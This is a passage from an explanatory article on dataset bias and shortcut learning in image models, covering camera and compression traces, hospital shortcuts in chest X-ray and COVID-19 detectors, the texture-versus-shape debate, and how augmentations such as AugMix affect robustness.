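|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Map of distances from the camera | 73.1% |
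| Map of the type of object at each pixel | 69.8% |
| Paragraph describing the image | 66.1% |
| One sentence describing the image | 63.8% |
| Boxes labelled with object names | 61.9% |
| Same pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |

The maps and outlines may still contain traces of image size. For instance, if the software drew an outline on a small image before enlarging it, the line would be thicker. The caption result is much harder to explain this way. A language model wrote the captions, and the classifier received only text, yet it reached 63.8% accuracy from a single sentence. Image quality could affect the wording slightly, but it is unlikely to raise accuracy 30 points above chance.

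Zeng and colleagues also tried a rule that identifies the main object in an image and picks the collection where that object is most common. The rule uses the collection names only to count objects, with no other training. It was right 50.4% of the time, more often than clustering. The content of the three collections therefore differs considerably more than the clustering result suggests, although the 82% to 87% accuracy that classifiers reach on full images also reflects traces of size and processing.

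The studies largely agree on how the datasets differ in content. Saleknia and Sabokrou looked at the images that clustering had matched correctly and found mostly people, interiors and clothing in CC, product pictures in DataComp and outdoor scenes in YFCC. A second model assigned 84% to 86% of each group to the expected theme. That figure overstates how typical the themes are, because both the themes and the percentages come only from correctly matched images.

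Zeng and colleagues analysed captions of random samples and likewise found outdoor scenes and human activity in YFCC, products on plain backgrounds in DataComp and a mixture in CC. They trace these differences to how each dataset was built. For example, YFCC comes from Flickr, where users upload personal photographs and landscapes, while DataComp's filter favoured images resembling those in ImageNet, which tend to show a single object.

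### Camera and compression traces

Size is one of many traces that people rarely notice. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes an experiment in which Dhar and Shamir cut a 20-by-20-pixel patch of blank background from the corner of each image. For a collection of face photographs, a network trained on the patches identified the right person 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.6% for guessing. A high score on such a collection is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises faces. Each person may have sat for all their pictures in one session, so the lighting on the wall could have identified them. For endoscopy images, a network trained on the patches identified the right category 30.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

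Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, looked for such traces in 47 vision encoders, the networks that turn images into representations for other systems to use. They compressed each ImageNet picture at one of six JPEG levels, chosen at random, and trained a linear classifier to recover the level from the representation alone. The classifier was right more than 80% of the time with some encoders trained to match images with captions, such as CLIP, compared with 17% by chance. Encoders trained without labels or captions, including DINOv2, generally retained the least information about the compression level.

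Cameras also leave traces in the images they take. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with camera data and covered 95% of each image to hide its content, leaving only a border. A classifier using any of the caption-trained encoders could still identify the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and with some encoders more than 30%, where chance is 11%. The training and test pictures came from different photographers, so the classifier couldn't succeed by recognising a particular person's style.

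To test whether the traces interfere with a task, the team photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a modern smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one picture of a pair, an encoder had to find the other among many distractors. Every encoder did worse when the distractors came from the same type of camera as the given picture. For some, the success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 85%, because they encoded different scenes taken with the same type of camera as more similar than the same scene taken with different types.

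*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos et al., 2026) explains why encoders retain this information. Photographers use different equipment and settings for different subjects. In a large web collection, for instance, football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Camera settings therefore help predict the subject, and training rewards an encoder for using them.

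They tested the explanation by creating such a link. They defined 22 compression settings and assigned one at random to each ImageNet class. Each training image then received its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. When p was zero, the trained network's representations revealed almost nothing about compression. As p increased, the representations revealed more about compression, and also more about resizing and camera manufacturer, which the team hadn't linked to the classes.

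When the link was strong, accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on test images compressed according to the same rule. The network that did worse on ordinary images would therefore have scored higher on an internal test that shared the link.

The links that occur naturally are much weaker. Stojnić and colleagues measured them with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a complete one. The association between class and compression was 0.047 in the standard version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version, and networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to compression. The two versions also differ in size and classes, so the controlled experiment is better evidence of causation.

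For camera settings, the team built three training sets of 6.4 million captioned images each, with associations between settings and subject of 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. Camera type consistently interfered most with the encoders trained on the set with the strongest association. The middle value, which reflects the web collection as it is, was far higher than the figures for compression in ImageNet.

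Even weak correlations can lower accuracy somewhat. Researchers added a layer to existing encoders and trained it to hide compression traces. Accuracy on corrupted photographs, artworks and sketches improved in many cases, especially for the encoders most sensitive to these traces, but it sometimes fell for less sensitive ones such as DINOv2.

### Separability and failure on a task

A model can still work when its training and test images are easy to tell apart. In one experiment, Ramos and colleagues processed all training images one way and all test images another. Many encoders could recognise the processing with high accuracy, yet object classification was typically only slightly worse than when all images were processed the same way. The effects were large when the processing was linked to the classes, so that images of the wrong class shared the test image's compression and images of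 the right class did not. A trace like this is harmful to the extent that a model uses it to predict the label and the link between them later changes. The same concern applies to networks that can recognise the hospital from an X-ray, which the next section discusses.

The reverse is possible too. Like any check on unlabelled images, dataset classification can't detect a concept shift that leaves P(x) unchanged.

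Collections that are hard to separate may still be better substitutes for each other. Liu and He tested every combination of three collections out of six. Only the four combinations that included both DataComp and LAION, which come from the same web crawl, gave less than 80% accuracy. They also trained networks to match altered copies of the same picture and measured the loss on each collection, where lower is better. On LAION, a network trained on LAION had a loss of 1.78, compared with 1.80 for one trained on DataComp and 2.76 for one trained on YFCC.

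This loss measures how well a network matches pictures, and success on a practical task could follow a different pattern. DataComp and LAION also have similar content, filtering and typical image sizes, so we can't tell which of these made the transfer easier. Torralba and Efros's second test, training on one collection and testing on another, measures the drop in task performance directly, but the labels in both collections must mean the same thing.

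## Why do models rely on cues that fail elsewhere?

Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation, lowers a model's average error on the training data. It therefore favours any cue that helps to predict the label, even one unrelated to the object or disease in the picture, such as a trace of the scanner or hospital. A cue that predicts the label in the training data but not under the new conditions is called a shortcut.

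### How training arrives at a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the objects by their location instead of their appearance, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance once location no longer matched the label.

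At least three rules fit those training pictures: one based on shape, one on location and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three would also pass an internal test, so neither the training data nor the test distinguishes the intended rule from the other two. Which rule the network learns then depends on which cue it picks up most easily. This network gave every pixel its own weight, so it could read location almost directly. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarises other research showing that when easy features are enough to classify correctly, networks tend to learn them instead of the features that make up the object.

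A shortcut doesn't have to be perfect to win. Suppose half the patients in a set of X-rays are sick. A marker in the corner matches the diagnosis in 95% of the images, and a shadow in the lung matches it in 80%, independently of the marker. If the marker points to disease and the lung looks clear, Bayes' rule gives the odds of disease as

(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.20 / 0.80) = 4.75 to 1

The most accurate rule therefore follows the marker whenever the two cues disagree, and it is right 95% of the time. At a hospital where the marker is unrelated to disease, the same rule is right 50% of the time, while a model that used only the shadow would still be right 80% of the time. Collecting more X-rays from the first hospital wouldn't help, because following the marker is the best rule there.

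Geometric augmentation would have fixed the star and moon network. Random shifts put both objects all over the frame, so location stops predicting the label. Shifts don't change the number of white pixels, though, and only rescaled copies would break that rule. In general, let c(x) be the value of a cue in image x, and suppose that no transformation t in the set T changes it:

c(t(x)) = c(x)

Every copy then has the same cue and label as its original. P(y | c) is the same among the copies as among the originals, so using the cue lowers the average loss as much as before.

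The grass around a cow mostly survives shifts and rotations, although a tight crop may remove it. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and one that might label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. (Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds, imitates this problem, and a later section uses it to compare training remedies.)

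### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The imaginary pneumonia detector in the earlier sections has a real counterpart. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 1.2% of the 112,120 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 34.2% of the 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital, and 1.0% of the 3,807 from Indiana University's network.

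The team trained a standard convolutional network on the NIH images, the Mount Sinai images and both together. They put all of each patient's images in either the training data or the test data, and used the Indiana images only for external testing. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia.

| Training data | Test: NIH | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: both pooled | Test: Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
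| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The joint model excelled only when the test mixed images from NIH and Mount Sinai. On images from either hospital alone, it did about as well as the model trained only on that hospital. The drop from 0.931 on its internal test to 0.815 on Indiana images may therefore overstate how much skill it lost.

The explanation lies in how the AUC counts pairs of sick and healthy patients. Pooling two hospitals with different disease rates can raise the AUC, because the hospital itself then helps to predict the diagnosis. Consider a rule that ignores the lungs and scores every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one:

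1. Mount Sinai has 14,515 positive images and NIH has 1,353, so Mount Sinai supplies 91.5% of the positives.
2. Mount Sinai has 27,881 negative images and NIH has 110,767, so NIH supplies 79.9% of the negatives.
3. The rule ranks a pair correctly when the positive image comes from Mount Sinai and the negative one from NIH. This happens in 0.915 × 0.799 = 73.1% of pairs.
4. In 25.2% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital. The rule ties, which counts as half.

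AUC = 0.731 + ½ × 0.252 ≈ 0.857

Zech and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.861 for this rule on their test images. A model could therefore reach a score that many papers would present as a good result, without detecting pneumonia at all.

Within a single hospital, the joint model ranked about 79% of pairs correctly. Given the same shares, it must have correctly ranked roughly 98% or more of the pairs with a sick Mount Sinai patient and a healthy NIH patient to reach 0.931 overall. The pooled score therefore overstated how well the model recognised pneumonia, which explains much of the apparent drop at Indiana.

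A separate network identified the hospital for 99.95% of NIH test images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the token wouldn't have hidden the hospital. When the team divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, the network attributed an average of 36 regions per image to NIH with at least 95% certainty.

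The problem can also occur when a model is trained at a single hospital. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so a model could use where an X-ray was taken as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images manually.

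### Isolating the cause

To test whether networks use the hospital to predict pneumonia, Zech and colleagues assembled five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. They trained a network on each cohort and tested it on new cases from the same cohort and on data from Indiana. The third column of the table shows the result of the calculation above for each cohort.

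| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Internal AUC | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the training hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, the network did about as well at Indiana as on its internal test. The more the rates differed, the higher the internal AUC rose, whichever hospital had more pneumonia. Since the hospitals, cohort sizes and overall rate stayed the same, the difference in rates must have caused the rise.

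The evidence that the shortcut made the networks worse at Indiana is weaker. Only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence intervals for the balanced cohort (0.645 to 0.819) and the cohort in the first row (0.552 to 0.730) overlap. In the main experiment, the joint model had the highest Indiana AUC of the three models, even though pneumonia rates at its two training hospitals differed 28-fold. But its confidence interval also overlaps with those of the other two models, and it was trained on more images.

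The experiment also can't show which features the networks used, or why the original rates differed so much. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. Labelling also contributed, because the software that processed Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the one used for the other two datasets.

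### COVID-19 detectors

Many early datasets for detecting COVID-19 tied the diagnosis to the image source even more closely than the Mount Sinai and NIH data did, because all the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset by combining 408 positive images, taken from figures in scientific papers and from websites, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Their networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

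The Spanish images were meant to be a fairer dataset, since both classes came from the same region and the same research team published both. Networks trained on them still did well on internal tests and poorly on the first dataset. The negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, in different years, which may have left enough differences for the networks to exploit.

DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the gap. Simpler models had the same gap, so the size of the network didn't explain it. The gap might also have come from a concept shift, because X-rays chosen for publication probably show clearer signs of disease than those of everyone with a positive swab. The team therefore counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, and the gap remained.

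They also altered the images directly. In one pair of X-rays, they swapped the markers that show left and right. The healthy patient's predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and the infected patient's fell by 5.63. Swapping the markers had a significantly larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size, based on 1,000 such patches. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where shoulders tended to appear in the positive images, also raised the prediction. These results come from individual images and don't show how much the networks' overall performance depended on each cue.

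Shoulder position is a positional bias, so shifted copies of the images could weaken it, but they wouldn't change the style of the marker. The networks also detected some signs of disease, because the maps of influential pixels sometimes highlighted the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. They inferred this from the drop in performance on external data and from the image experiments, and did not measure it directly.

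An external test can miss a shortcut that also works at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, part of the external score may come from it. In a clearer example from Zech and colleagues, a model might learn to detect the chest tube that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. It could pass tests at many hospitals and still miss the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

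Some researchers still test COVID-19 detectors only within a pooled collection. In *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) penalise a network for attending to areas outside the lungs or depending too heavily on texture, shape or brightness. Its F1 score rose from 0.899 to 0.931 on a collection drawn from many hospitals and datasets. Because the training and test images came from the same collection, the gain doesn't show that the network stopped using traces of an image's source, which can lie inside the lungs as well as outside them. The team also appears to have added flipped and rotated copies of images from the rarer classes before dividing the data, in which case versions of one X-ray could have ended up in both the training and test sets.

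### How often radiology models do worse elsewhere

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed studies published between January 2015 and April 2021 and found that 70 of 86 algorithms (81%) did at least slightly worse on external data. The loss was at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 algorithms, and at least 0.10 for 21. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) cites the 81% figure as background.

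If external data made no difference, about half of the algorithms would look worse by chance, so finding that 81% did is good evidence of a general tendency. Just over half of all the algorithms lost less than 0.05 or nothing, so 81% is not a failure rate. The studies covered different diseases, kinds of scan and measures of performance, and Yu and colleagues could not pool them into a single estimate. They found no study characteristic that predicted the size of the drop.

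The newer review by Suleman and colleagues covers 2022 to mid-2025 but found only six studies of CT or MRI that met its criteria. The median drop in AUC was about 0.03, but a single error rate can change far more. In one study, a detector of neck fractures found 85% of fractures in internal testing and 86% in a group of older patients, but the share of patients without fractures that it wrongly flagged rose from 6% to 30%. Suleman and colleagues judged this study to have a high risk of bias in how it selected patients.

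Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues (2025) ran the largest recent test in this group, reported in *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification*. They took a network trained on inpatients at a Boston hospital and tested it on 259,361 X-rays from veterans at outpatient clinics. The AUC did not change significantly for 12 of the 14 findings, although the Boston test set had only 293 patients, so the comparison could have missed moderate changes. The AUC fell from 0.876 to 0.793 for medical devices such as tubes, and from 0.727 to 0.519, little better than chance, for an enlarged central chest area.

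Annotation shift may explain some of this. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and when the team switched to a newer program, the AUC for the enlarged chest area on the veterans' data rose from 0.519 to 0.600. For pneumonia, changing the program raised the AUC by 0.07, more than the 0.03 lost in moving from the Boston data to the veterans' data.

Equipment can have a similar effect in other scans. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. Models trained on one manufacturer's scanners or one protocol lost an average of 0.05 in AUC when tested on scans from another manufacturer or protocol.

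Some models perform as well or better on data from a new source. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* lists an MRI model whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at a new hospital, alongside a voice model whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78. Yu and colleagues advise caution when external scores exceed internal ones, since the cause may be leakage or an unrepresentative test set.

In recent radiology studies, AUC often drops by a few hundredths when the test data differ from the training data, with much larger failures on particular findings or patients. These studies don't show how much of the loss comes from shortcuts, because patients, equipment and labels usually changed together.

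### The dispute over texture and shape

Texture is the best-known candidate for a shortcut in everyday photographs. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and showed 1,280 of these images to people and to convolutional networks (CNNs). Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used network, and between 17% and 43% for three other networks.

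Local texture may be enough to classify most ImageNet pictures. A network given only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, without their arrangement, included the right class among its top five predictions for 70% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. After retraining on pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, where texture no longer predicted the class, ResNet-50 classified by shape 81% of the time. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training data, as expected from the account of shortcuts above.

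Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original test. The borrowed textures also carried colour and small pieces of shape, and they covered both the object and the background, so the texture class took up more of the image. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Their own test weakens one cue at a time and measures how much accuracy remains. It smooths away fine texture, removes colour, or cuts the image into a grid and shuffles the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up the parts. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original images.

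| | Texture smoothed | Outline broken (3×3) | Parts broken (6×6) | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks depended mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, and that better training reduces this dependence. CLIP, trained to match images with captions, came very close to people.

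The comparison between columns is inexact. This kind of smoothing left about half of the texture in place by the paper's own measures, so the 80% may understate how much ResNet-50 relied on texture. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces, which could lower a network's accuracy for reasons unrelated to shape.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues counted repeated small objects, such as a wall of bottles, as texture, while Burgert and colleagues would count the form of each bottle as local shape. Both found that the older ResNet-50 relied more on local detail than people do. Geirhos and colleagues used a conflict test, which shows which cue a model follows when two cues point to different classes. Burgert and colleagues used a suppression test, which shows how well a model performs when one cue is missing. A model can follow texture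 when cues conflict and still perform well without it. Both situations can arise in a new setting, so both tests are needed.

Burgert and colleagues also applied their test to other kinds of images, using the same ResNet-50 design. Models for everyday photographs depended most on shape, models for satellite and aerial images were the most sensitive to the loss of texture, and medical models depended more on colour, except on chest X-rays, which are colourless. Since the design was the same, the differences must come largely from the data and the task.

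Relying on shape isn't always safer. Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, trained a separate ResNet-50 with each of 39 augmentations and tested them on 17 sets of altered images. Networks that relied more on shape usually did better on sketches, silhouettes and other changes of style, but worse on noisy or blurred pictures.

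## How far do colour changes, noise, style changes and generated images help?

Besides moving, turning and resizing training images, developers can change their colours, add blur or noise, convert photographs to other styles, or add computer-generated images to the training set. Each method mainly helps with test images that resemble the altered or generated ones, and some make a model worse at recognising particular classes.

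### What each technique imitates

The training procedure is the same as for geometric augmentation, but the set T contains further kinds of transformation.

| Technique | What it does to the image | Mismatch it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Colour jitter | Changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue | Different lighting, cameras or dyes |
| Blur | Removes fine detail | Poor focus, movement or low resolution |
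| Noise | Varies pixel values at random | Weak light or a poor detector |
| Style transfer | Replaces texture and colour, keeps the layout | Paintings, drawings and unusual surfaces |
| AugMix | Blends several altered copies | A range of mild distortions |
| Generative augmentation | Creates a new image | Whatever variation the generator can produce |

Colour changes can weaken a shortcut that shifts and rotations preserve. If one hospital's X-rays are darker and its patients are sicker, darkness helps predict disease. Randomly changing the brightness of the training images makes that cue unreliable. But it doesn't change the shape of the metal marker in the corner, so a network could still use the marker to recognise the hospital.

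Tissue slides are a good case for colour augmentation because the physics behind their colour differences is well understood. *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes Camelyon17, a tumour-detection benchmark of microscope images from five hospitals. The hospitals differ in how they stain tissue, how they acquire images and which patients they treat.

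Pathologists usually stain tissue with two dyes, one that colours cell nuclei purple and one that colours the rest pink. Each dye absorbs light in proportion to how much of it is present, so for each colour channel of a pixel

−log(I / I₀) = a·h + b·e

Here I₀ is the light entering the tissue, I is the light that comes through, h and e are how strongly the two dyes absorb that colour, and a and b are the amounts of dye. The red, green and blue channels give three equations for two unknowns, so software can estimate a and b. It can then multiply each by a random factor, say 1.2 and 0.9, and compute the new colours. The result shows the same cells as another laboratory might have stained them, so any tumour label still applies.

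This addresses only one of the three differences between the hospitals. The altered slides still come from the same patients, and any difference in sharpness between microscopes remains.

### AugMix

A developer who doesn't know what the new images will look like can't target a single difference. Training on one distortion isn't a good substitute, because networks tend to memorise it. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, cite earlier experiments in which networks trained on some kinds of blur failed on others. Their method, AugMix, produces more varied copies without making them unrecognisable:

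1. Build three chains, each consisting of one to three randomly chosen operations, such as rotating the image, shifting it or reducing its number of colours.
2. Apply each chain to the original image x and average the three results with random weights.
3. Blend that average with x, again with a random weight.
4. Repeat the process to get a second altered copy.
5. Train the network to classify x correctly and to give similar predictions for x and both copies.

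The last step uses the loss

L(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀, p₁, p₂)

where p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the predicted class probabilities for the original and the two copies, and λ sets the weight of the second term. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is zero when the three predictions are identical and grows as they move away from their average.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested AugMix on pictures with 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression, each at five levels of severity. On the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, one network's error rate fell from 27.5% with standard flips and crops to 10.9% with AugMix. Cutout, which masks a random part of each training picture, raised the error rate slightly, from 27.5% to 28.9%, although masking can improve accuracy on uncorrupted pictures.

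To keep the test fair, the AugMix paper removed every operation that overlapped with the test corruptions, including changes to colour, contrast, brightness and sharpness, and used no noise or blur in training. The gain therefore seemed to show that AugMix prepares networks for corruptions they have never encountered.

### Similarity between training copies and test images

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, questioned whether removing the same operations is enough. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with one kind of transformation. As in AugMix, they overlaid randomly altered copies of each picture. They then tested the networks on motion blur, which wasn't used in training. Geometric transformations helped considerably, but colour transformations didn't help at all.

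The reason is how motion blur arises. A camera that moves while the shutter is open records a series of shifted images on top of one another:

blurred image = (1/K) × (shift₁(x) + shift₂(x) + … + shift_K(x))

Overlaying a few shifted copies of a picture has nearly the same effect as blurring it. The training set therefore contained images very similar to the blurred test images, even though nobody had added blur.

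Mintun and colleagues then looked for a general way to measure such resemblance. They took a network trained with only the default augmentation and used its last hidden layer, f̂, to describe images as lists of numbers. A transformation t is represented by the average change it causes:

f(t) = average over images x of [ f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x) ]

The minimal sample distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is

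d = min over a in A of ‖ f(a) − average over c of f(c) ‖

where A is a large random sample of the scheme's transformations (100,000 in the experiments) and c ranges over random versions of the corruption. The distance is small if even one transformation in the sample resembles the typical corruption.

They used the closest transformation rather than the average one because a network can apparently learn to handle a distortion from a few examples, even if the scheme doesn't resemble the corruption on average. In another experiment, they trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the image, and tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise.

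To test the measure, they took nine common operations, five geometric and four that change colour, and trained networks with each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the distance and the error rate had a rank correlation above 0.6, where 1 would mean that both put the combinations in the same order. Brightness was one exception, perhaps because a single number that varies so much between pictures is hard to capture in these features.

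If the gains come from augmentations resembling the test corruptions, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues designed 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of ImageNet, to form a new set called ImageNet-C-bar. They made the selection before looking at how the augmentation methods performed, and matched the severity so that an ordinarily trained network would do about equally well on both sets. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50 networks, and its last column shows how much of each method's improvement over ordinary training remained on the new set.

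| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flips and crops | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment (operations found by automated search) | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Style transfer | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| DeepAugment (distorts an internal representation) | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
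| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian look equally good on ImageNet-C, but Patch Gaussian loses almost all of its advantage on the new set. Patch Gaussian's training noise is very close to some of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, which include Gaussian noise. Five other models, which owe their robustness mainly to more data or different designs, show no consistent drop on the new set, so it isn't simply harder.

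Style transfer is harder to explain this way, because a repainted photograph doesn't look much like any of the corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that it mainly helps with fine-grained patterns, which are less common in the new set. Style transfer lowered the error on one such pattern, single-frequency noise, from 79.0% to 69.2%.

The "improvement kept" figures depend heavily on which corruptions researchers choose. Without two of the ten, a type of dark noise and a checkerboard mask, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had error rates of 57.3% and 57.2%, barely better than the 57.4% for ordinary training. AugMix would have had 54.3%. Mintun and colleagues chose the new corruptions to be dissimilar, so real cameras may produce problems closer to those in the training copies.

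They give several reasons for optimism. Learning carries over between similar distortions, so training on a simple operation such as shifting can prepare a network for a more complicated one such as motion blur. Only a small share of the training copies has to resemble the new images, and adding unrelated operations usually does little harm. A broad augmentation scheme could therefore cover many unknown corruptions. AugMix and DeepAugment still helped on the new set of corruptions. The paper recommends developing augmentations on one set of corruptions and testing them on a dissimilar one, just as developers keep test images separate from training images.

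### Which mistakes augmentation changes

Corruptions are artificial, but photographs also vary naturally in lighting, pose and background. Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, recorded this variation for all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and 12,000 training images. Annotators compared each image with three typical pictures of its class and marked which of sixteen factors made it different:

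- position and visibility: pose, partial view, blocked by an object, blocked by a person, several objects
- size and light: smaller, larger, brighter, darker
- appearance: background, colour, shape, texture, pattern, style, and subcategory, such as an unusual breed of dog

For most of the analysis, the team kept only the main factor for each image, which they chose by comparing the marked factors with the annotator's written explanation. They then examined 2,200 models using the error ratio:

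error ratio = error rate on images with the factor / error rate on all images

A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference to the error rate. For a vision transformer that got 84% of the images right, the ratios for texture, subcategory and blocked objects were between 2.02 and 2.11. It therefore got about a third of those images wrong, compared with 16% overall.

Models with different designs, training data and training methods had very similar weaknesses. More training data raised accuracy across the factors. Methods intended to make models robust, including AutoAugment, did not significantly improve accuracy on individual factors, even though AutoAugment lowers error on ImageNet-C. Some of the ratios are uncertain because the factors are rare, with texture the main factor in only 283 images and style in 44, compared with 15,031 for pose. The original ImageNet labels were also less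 accurate for the factors on which models did worst, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be labelling errors.

Idrissi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random starting point and the strength of one augmentation. Stronger random cropping lowered the error ratio for pose and partial views, as expected, and also for pattern, but raised it for subcategory. Stronger colour jitter lowered the ratio for colour and brightness but raised it for pose. Blurring the training images lowered it for texture and subcategory but raised it for pose.

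They describe this as a loss of robustness to pose, but the error ratio is the error rate on unusual poses divided by the overall error rate, so it can rise even when accuracy on those poses improves. For example, if colour jitter lowers the overall error rate from 30% to 25% and the error rate on unusual poses from 27% to 24%, the ratio for pose rises from 0.90 to 0.96.

This measure also forces a trade-off between factors. If each image has at most one main factor, and images without one are counted as their own group, the ratios must average 1 when weighted by group size, so a lower ratio for colour means a higher one elsewhere. The experiment shows that colour jitter made pose a larger share of the remaining errors, which matters to a developer if the new setting involves unusual angles. It doesn't establish that colour jitter made networks recognise fewer objects in unusual poses.

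### Harm to particular classes

An augmentation can also raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy for some classes. The best-known evidence concerns random cropping, a geometric augmentation. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun trained 20 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at each of several cropping strengths. Cropping raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy for barn spiders from 68% to 46% and for academic gowns from 62% to 40%.

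The harm can persist when someone reuses the network. When the team trained a new final layer to recognise plants and animals, cropping during the original training still lowered accuracy on one species from 70% to 30%.

Balestriero and colleagues explain this by the strength at which a transformation stops preserving the label, which differs between classes. If f*(x) is the correct label of x, a transformation t preserves it when

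f*(t(x)) = f*(x)

A network trained to give every altered image its original label will learn the wrong label whenever the alteration changes the correct one. Colour jitter can arguably cause this error. A red car recoloured green is still a car, but a lemon recoloured green looks like a lime.

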